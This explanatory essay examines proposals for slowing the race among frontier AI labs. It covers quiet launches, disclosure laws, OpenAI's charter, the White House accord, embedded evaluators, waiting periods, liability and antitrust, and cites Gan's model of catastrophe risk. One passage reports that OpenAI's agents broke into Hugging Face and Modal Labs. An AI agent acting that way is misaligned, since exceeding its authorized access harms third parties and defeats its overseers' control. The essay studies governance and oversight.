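An agreement to slow down can fail because a lab still gains by moving first, a competitor stays out, or nobody would notice a breach. Any practice meant to slow a race therefore raises the questions of which incentive it changes, who has to take part, how others would detect cheating, and what evidence there is that it works. Proposals range from steps a single lab can take, such as launching without publicity, to rules that only governments could enforce.

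### Launching quietly, or later

OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, and gave "acceleration risk" as one reason. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that came with the model, briefly describes this as the risk that a launch could set off a race in which safety standards decline, bad norms spread and powerful AI arrives sooner.

OpenAI recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to GPT-4's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of acceleration. The forecasters expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or promoted GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

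The system card gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how large an effect the forecasters expected. OpenAI called its approach experimental. It didn't wait the extra six months, so nobody knows whether the forecasters were right about the delay. A delay might have achieved little by then, because Google and Microsoft had already changed their plans after ChatGPT.

OpenAI also said recent launches had taught it that a quiet approach to publicity can have limited effect, "in particular when novel accessible capabilities are concerned". It didn't name ChatGPT, but the description fits, because OpenAI announced ChatGPT quietly and users' screenshots spread the news anyway. A quiet launch probably works better for something like an API, which takes some skill to use and is harder to show to friends.

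A lab can launch quietly or late without anyone else's agreement, so there is no cheating to detect. But a lab that waits alone may lose its place to a rival, as Amodei thinks Anthropic did with the first Claude. A delay also only postpones when others learn how much demand there is, so it makes the eventual race safer only if somebody uses the extra months to prepare.

### Disclosure before release

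Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to require or encourage labs to describe a model's dangers around the time of its release. Their rules differ most in who gets the information and in how they treat models that a lab uses only internally:

| Rule or practice | What the lab reveals | To whom and when | Internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary, but a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act) | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office, around the time the model goes on the market | Partly, since labs must assess risks during development |
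| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Its safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents | The public, by the day of release; the state, within 15 days of an incident | Yes, through regular confidential summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Its safety framework and serious incidents | The public; the state, within 72 hours of an incident | Yes, if an incident involves one |
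| Government testing before release (mostly voluntary) | The model itself | Government testers, usually some weeks before release | Mostly models that the lab plans to release |

These disclosure requirements don't make a lab reveal how many people want its product, so they are unlikely to set off a race over demand. They are meant to make it riskier for a lab to neglect safety, because regulators or whistleblowers may later show that it didn't follow the precautions it had to put on record. But California's law sets no minimum time for testing, so a lab that tested for one week could comply by honestly describing that week of testing.

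The penalties are also small. The New York law caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. If someone discovered a false statement, the damage to the company's reputation could be much greater than the fine.

California officials could learn about a model from the state's confidential summaries months before the model's release. Because competitors can't see them, the summaries would do little to help rival labs enforce an agreement among themselves, since each lab would at least need to know whether the others were complying.

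Government testing is the only practice that has clearly changed a launch date. Officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the public waited about two more weeks for it. But officials can make mistakes, and the order against Fable was a mistake if Anthropic's tests were right.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared its values, cared about safety, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". None of these rules requires such a commitment. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the late stages of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

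OpenAI's promise addresses the problem in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader cuts safety precautions because the team behind is ready to overtake. If the second team would rather help, the leader can be careful without being overtaken. But this works only if the leader believes the promise, and OpenAI kept broad discretion to judge which projects qualified and to settle the details case by case.

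OpenAI appears to have dropped the idea of stepping aside. Euronews (2026) found no mention of it in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026, in which the company said it had become a much larger force in the world. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that by September, OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI. If AGI was that close, at least one rival had plausibly met the two-year condition, yet OpenAI kept competing with all its rivals.

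### A letter from the labs' employees

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

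The AI workers who signed the open letter asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying in a statement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

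A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He said on a podcast that labs might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels".

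The letter commits no company to anything, so no company can break it. It could still matter by changing what the labs believe about each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms that are both willing to stop may race to disaster because each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing. The public signature of a competitor's chief executive or chief scientist is some evidence that the chance is higher, but not very strong evidence, because signing takes little sacrifice. Resigning takes more. Curi and colleagues report that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left the company in September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

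### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again. An independent board committee at each company should receive all the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

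The accord covers training as well as release, so it applies to models the public never sees. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that ignored the accord would be hard to catch. *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) points out that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, and that the accord mentions no penalties. Trump called it morally binding.

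The accord also doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much such a limit would matter. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If they avoid one, they compete for a prize, and each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning it.

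Slower research gives safety research more time to catch up. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3% a month. If a common rule bound all three labs, nobody could gain a head start and the labs would count the whole danger, so they would accept a month of delay that reduced it by only 0.25%.

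These are Gan's results, with the missing durations worked out from his formula:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 20 months at the others | 57% |
| All labs race but raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
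| A common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan uses the third row to illustrate the most the accord's audits might achieve. If they led every lab to do five times as much safety research, the labs would use part of the added safety to go faster. The risk would fall by about 21 percentage points, but the takeoff would end two months sooner. In the second row, one lab keeps a promise that its rivals don't make, and it gets 27% of the benefit of a common rule.

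The numbers are only illustrations. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability. He then chose κ to match that assumption, so the model isn't evidence that real labs race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a shared rule would reduce that chance to 3.8%. If the full-speed chance were below about 12%, no value of κ would make the labs race at the assumed speed.

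Gan's conclusion that the accord won't slow the race also follows almost directly from his model's assumption that audits can affect safety but not timing. Real audits might take time, and because the accord expects companies to fix the problems that auditors find, a serious problem could delay a release for weeks. Gan acknowledges that he didn't model how well the monitoring works. Still, a company can go faster without violating the accord.

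### Outside evaluators and a speed limit

Amodei's proposals would limit speed directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two weeks before the accord, Amodei (2026) called for every leading lab to host outside evaluators with access much like an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever other labs did. METR agreed to take on the role in October.

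Placing outside evaluators inside labs is the most serious attempt so far to solve the problem of detection. An evaluator working on site could notice, long before any release, that a lab was training something it hadn't disclosed. But the evaluator would have to be free to tell outsiders, and a lab that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement at any time.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of development as a whole. The speed limit would impose a waiting period during which a lab may not use a new model to help build its successors. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

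Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted one of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The difference is consistent with competitive pressure, because a lab that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, while a law would make them all wait. Anthropic said it might lengthen the wait. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

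How much a wait slows a lab depends on how fast the lab is already moving. During the wait, staff can still use the previous model. Suppose first that building the next model would take 120 days with the old model's help, and that the new model makes the work 20% faster. Then suppose that AI has become so capable that the next model would take 20 days with the old model's help and half that with the new one's:

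| | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to build the next model, at the slower pace | 100 | 102 | 110 | 115 |
| Days to build the next model, at the faster pace | 10 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

At the slower pace, Anthropic's 14 days would hardly matter, and 90 days would add only 15% to the time. At the faster pace, 14 days would add 70%, and either of the longer waits would double the time. The rule causes little delay now and would matter most if AI starts to improve itself very quickly, which is what Amodei worries about. The Straits Times reports that METR found AI was already helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

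A wait limits how a lab uses a model internally, but it doesn't stop the lab from rushing the model out to customers. Only someone inside the lab could check that staff were obeying the wait, so it depends on the evaluators.

Amodei also thinks voluntary practices can spread without a law, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives a lab a reason to be careful even if customers don't notice. The only evidence for this is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company that stays in front to set an example speeds up everyone behind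 it.

### Making a head start worth less

Two other approaches would change what a lab gains or loses by hurrying, without asking labs to trust each other.

The first is liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting AI companies to remain responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. In the worked example of months of testing, a lab that launched without testing faced a loss of 20, and each month of testing reduced that loss by 2. With a market worth 100, competition eliminated testing. Suppose an untested launch would also do 20 of harm to other people, and each month of testing would reduce that harm by 2. If the lab had to pay for that harm too, its loss would start at 40 and fall by 4 a month, and competition would cut testing to five months instead of zero.

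Liability doesn't require competitors to agree, and injured people have a reason to look for violations. But courts act after the harm, and a victim may be unable to prove which model helped a hacker. A big enough disaster would also cost more than any company could pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz both think liability isn't enough by itself.

The second approach is to make it easier for users to switch. If people could take their chat history and preferences to another company's chatbot, the first company to launch would permanently keep fewer of them. In Gan's model, halving the effect of a head start on a lab's odds extends the takeoff from 18 months to 29 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, nearly the same effect as a common rule that allows a year's delay. No one has tested this in the real market, and easier switching could also make a lab more anxious about falling behind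 for even a month. The leading company also has the least reason to make switching easier voluntarily.

### Competition law and the companies in front

Competitors who jointly agree to delay their products may be breaking competition law. In the worked example of months of testing, where the market is worth 100, the last two labs to launch would earn 15 each by racing. If they agreed to test for ten months, they would earn 35 and 15, a combined 50 instead of 30. Two companies with no interest in safety would also gain from this agreement, and their customers would still wait longer for the product.

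American law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, meaning that courts weigh the benefits against the damage to competition. He suggests treating safety standards and limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. The distinction isn't clean, since a lab that does less research will eventually have fewer new products to sell. A law firm he cites says that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

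Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. If a government sets a limit, the companies don't have to make a deal with each other. They could also report to an independent evaluator instead of to one another.

Others suspect that a slowdown would protect the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says in Curi and colleagues that tech companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

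In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more firms make a race more dangerous. A leading lab could cite both papers as a convenient argument for keeping competitors out. But neither paper measures what customers lose when they have only two suppliers, or what happens when two companies control a technology this powerful.

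How much a rule favors incumbents depends on its details. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget, which is one reason to exempt companies below a certain revenue. A waiting period most hurts a lab whose new model is much better than its old one, which will often be the leading lab. Mandatory evaluators would also be awkward for a company that supported a slowdown publicly but not privately.

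### Rivals who don't take part

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause, because the Chinese won't pause." Curi and colleagues report that he also said nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead of the United States in AI. His argument is the strongest objection to a purely American rule. If a Chinese lab were close behind and ignored the rule, an American slowdown could hand that lab the lead without making the world safer.

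Amodei shares the concern, and his first essay called for coordination with China as well as continued limits on selling it advanced chips. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That depends on the size of the lead. Almost any lead is large enough for a lab to wait two days, but not for the four extra years under Gan's unlimited common rule.

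This reply is in some tension with the older analysis in OpenAI's GPT-4 system card. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand there for competing products, and it listed existing export-control agreements among the many factors that could accelerate development. Controls may therefore slow foreign labs while giving their governments and customers more reason to support those labs.

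Open-weight models pose a different problem, because nobody can slow down a model that is already on thousands of computers. Gan finds that complete openness would end the race. If every lab published every discovery immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. He notes that real releases fall well short of this, since labs publish late, keep some research private and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. His model also leaves out people who would use published weights to cause harm. According to Willison, Anthropic has raised that danger but says it has never advocated a ban on open weights.

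An agreement among labs also wouldn't automatically bind outsiders who build on their models, as Steinberger did with OpenClaw.

### The cost of waiting

Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from AI sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, even a one-year slowdown could lead to many deaths, though nobody will be able to identify the people who would have lived.

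Gan's common rule leaves this out because it maximizes the labs' own expected value and doesn't include what customers gain. Based on his figures, the first year of delay seems the most valuable. Twelve months would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, about two fifths of the reduction from the full 51 months. A slowdown in research also doesn't have to mean less AI for customers in the meantime, because labs can use the freed computing power to serve more people with the models they already have.

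The case for some delay also depends on what the labs would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He argues that today's models are far more useful to study. During Anthropic's six-week delay, staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's own systems, according to The Straits Times. That figure comes from Amodei and doesn't show how many issues were serious, but it suggests there was useful work to do.

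### If ChatGPT had launched under these rules

Most of these practices assume that a lab knows it is about to do something important. OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a minor preview of an old model, so few of them would have applied:

| Practice | Effect on ChatGPT's launch in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Quiet launch | None, since the launch was already quiet |
| California and New York disclosure laws | None, since OpenAI's revenue and GPT-3.5's computing power were far below their thresholds |
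| Charter promise | None, since it concerned the last stage before AGI |
| White House accord | An audit of the model, but no check on how popular it might become |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | None, since OpenAI had finished training the model more than six months earlier |
| Liability | Some, since more users would mean more claims |

OpenAI could have limited sign-ups, which would have reduced the harm from any fault. But this would not have kept the demand secret for long, because competitors can learn almost as much from a waiting list of a million people as from a million users.

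Liability is the only practice in the table that adjusts automatically when a product is unexpectedly popular, because a lab's potential bill grows with the number of people the product harms. A law could do something similar by requiring further tests once a product passes a certain number of users.

The practices would have helped more at Google, where executives knew by December 2022 that they were in a race. A lab in that position could have promised to complete its planned tests even if a rival launched first. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework does nearly the opposite by letting the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases something dangerous.

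Under the accord, Google's reviewers would also have had somewhere else to take their concerns about Bard. A committee of independent directors would have received reports from the reviewers' team and from an outside auditor. An embedded evaluator could have read the reviewers' report before and after the head of their group reportedly removed its advice to block the release. The directors might still have let Google release Bard, but they would have known that two of the company's reviewers thought it wasn't ready.
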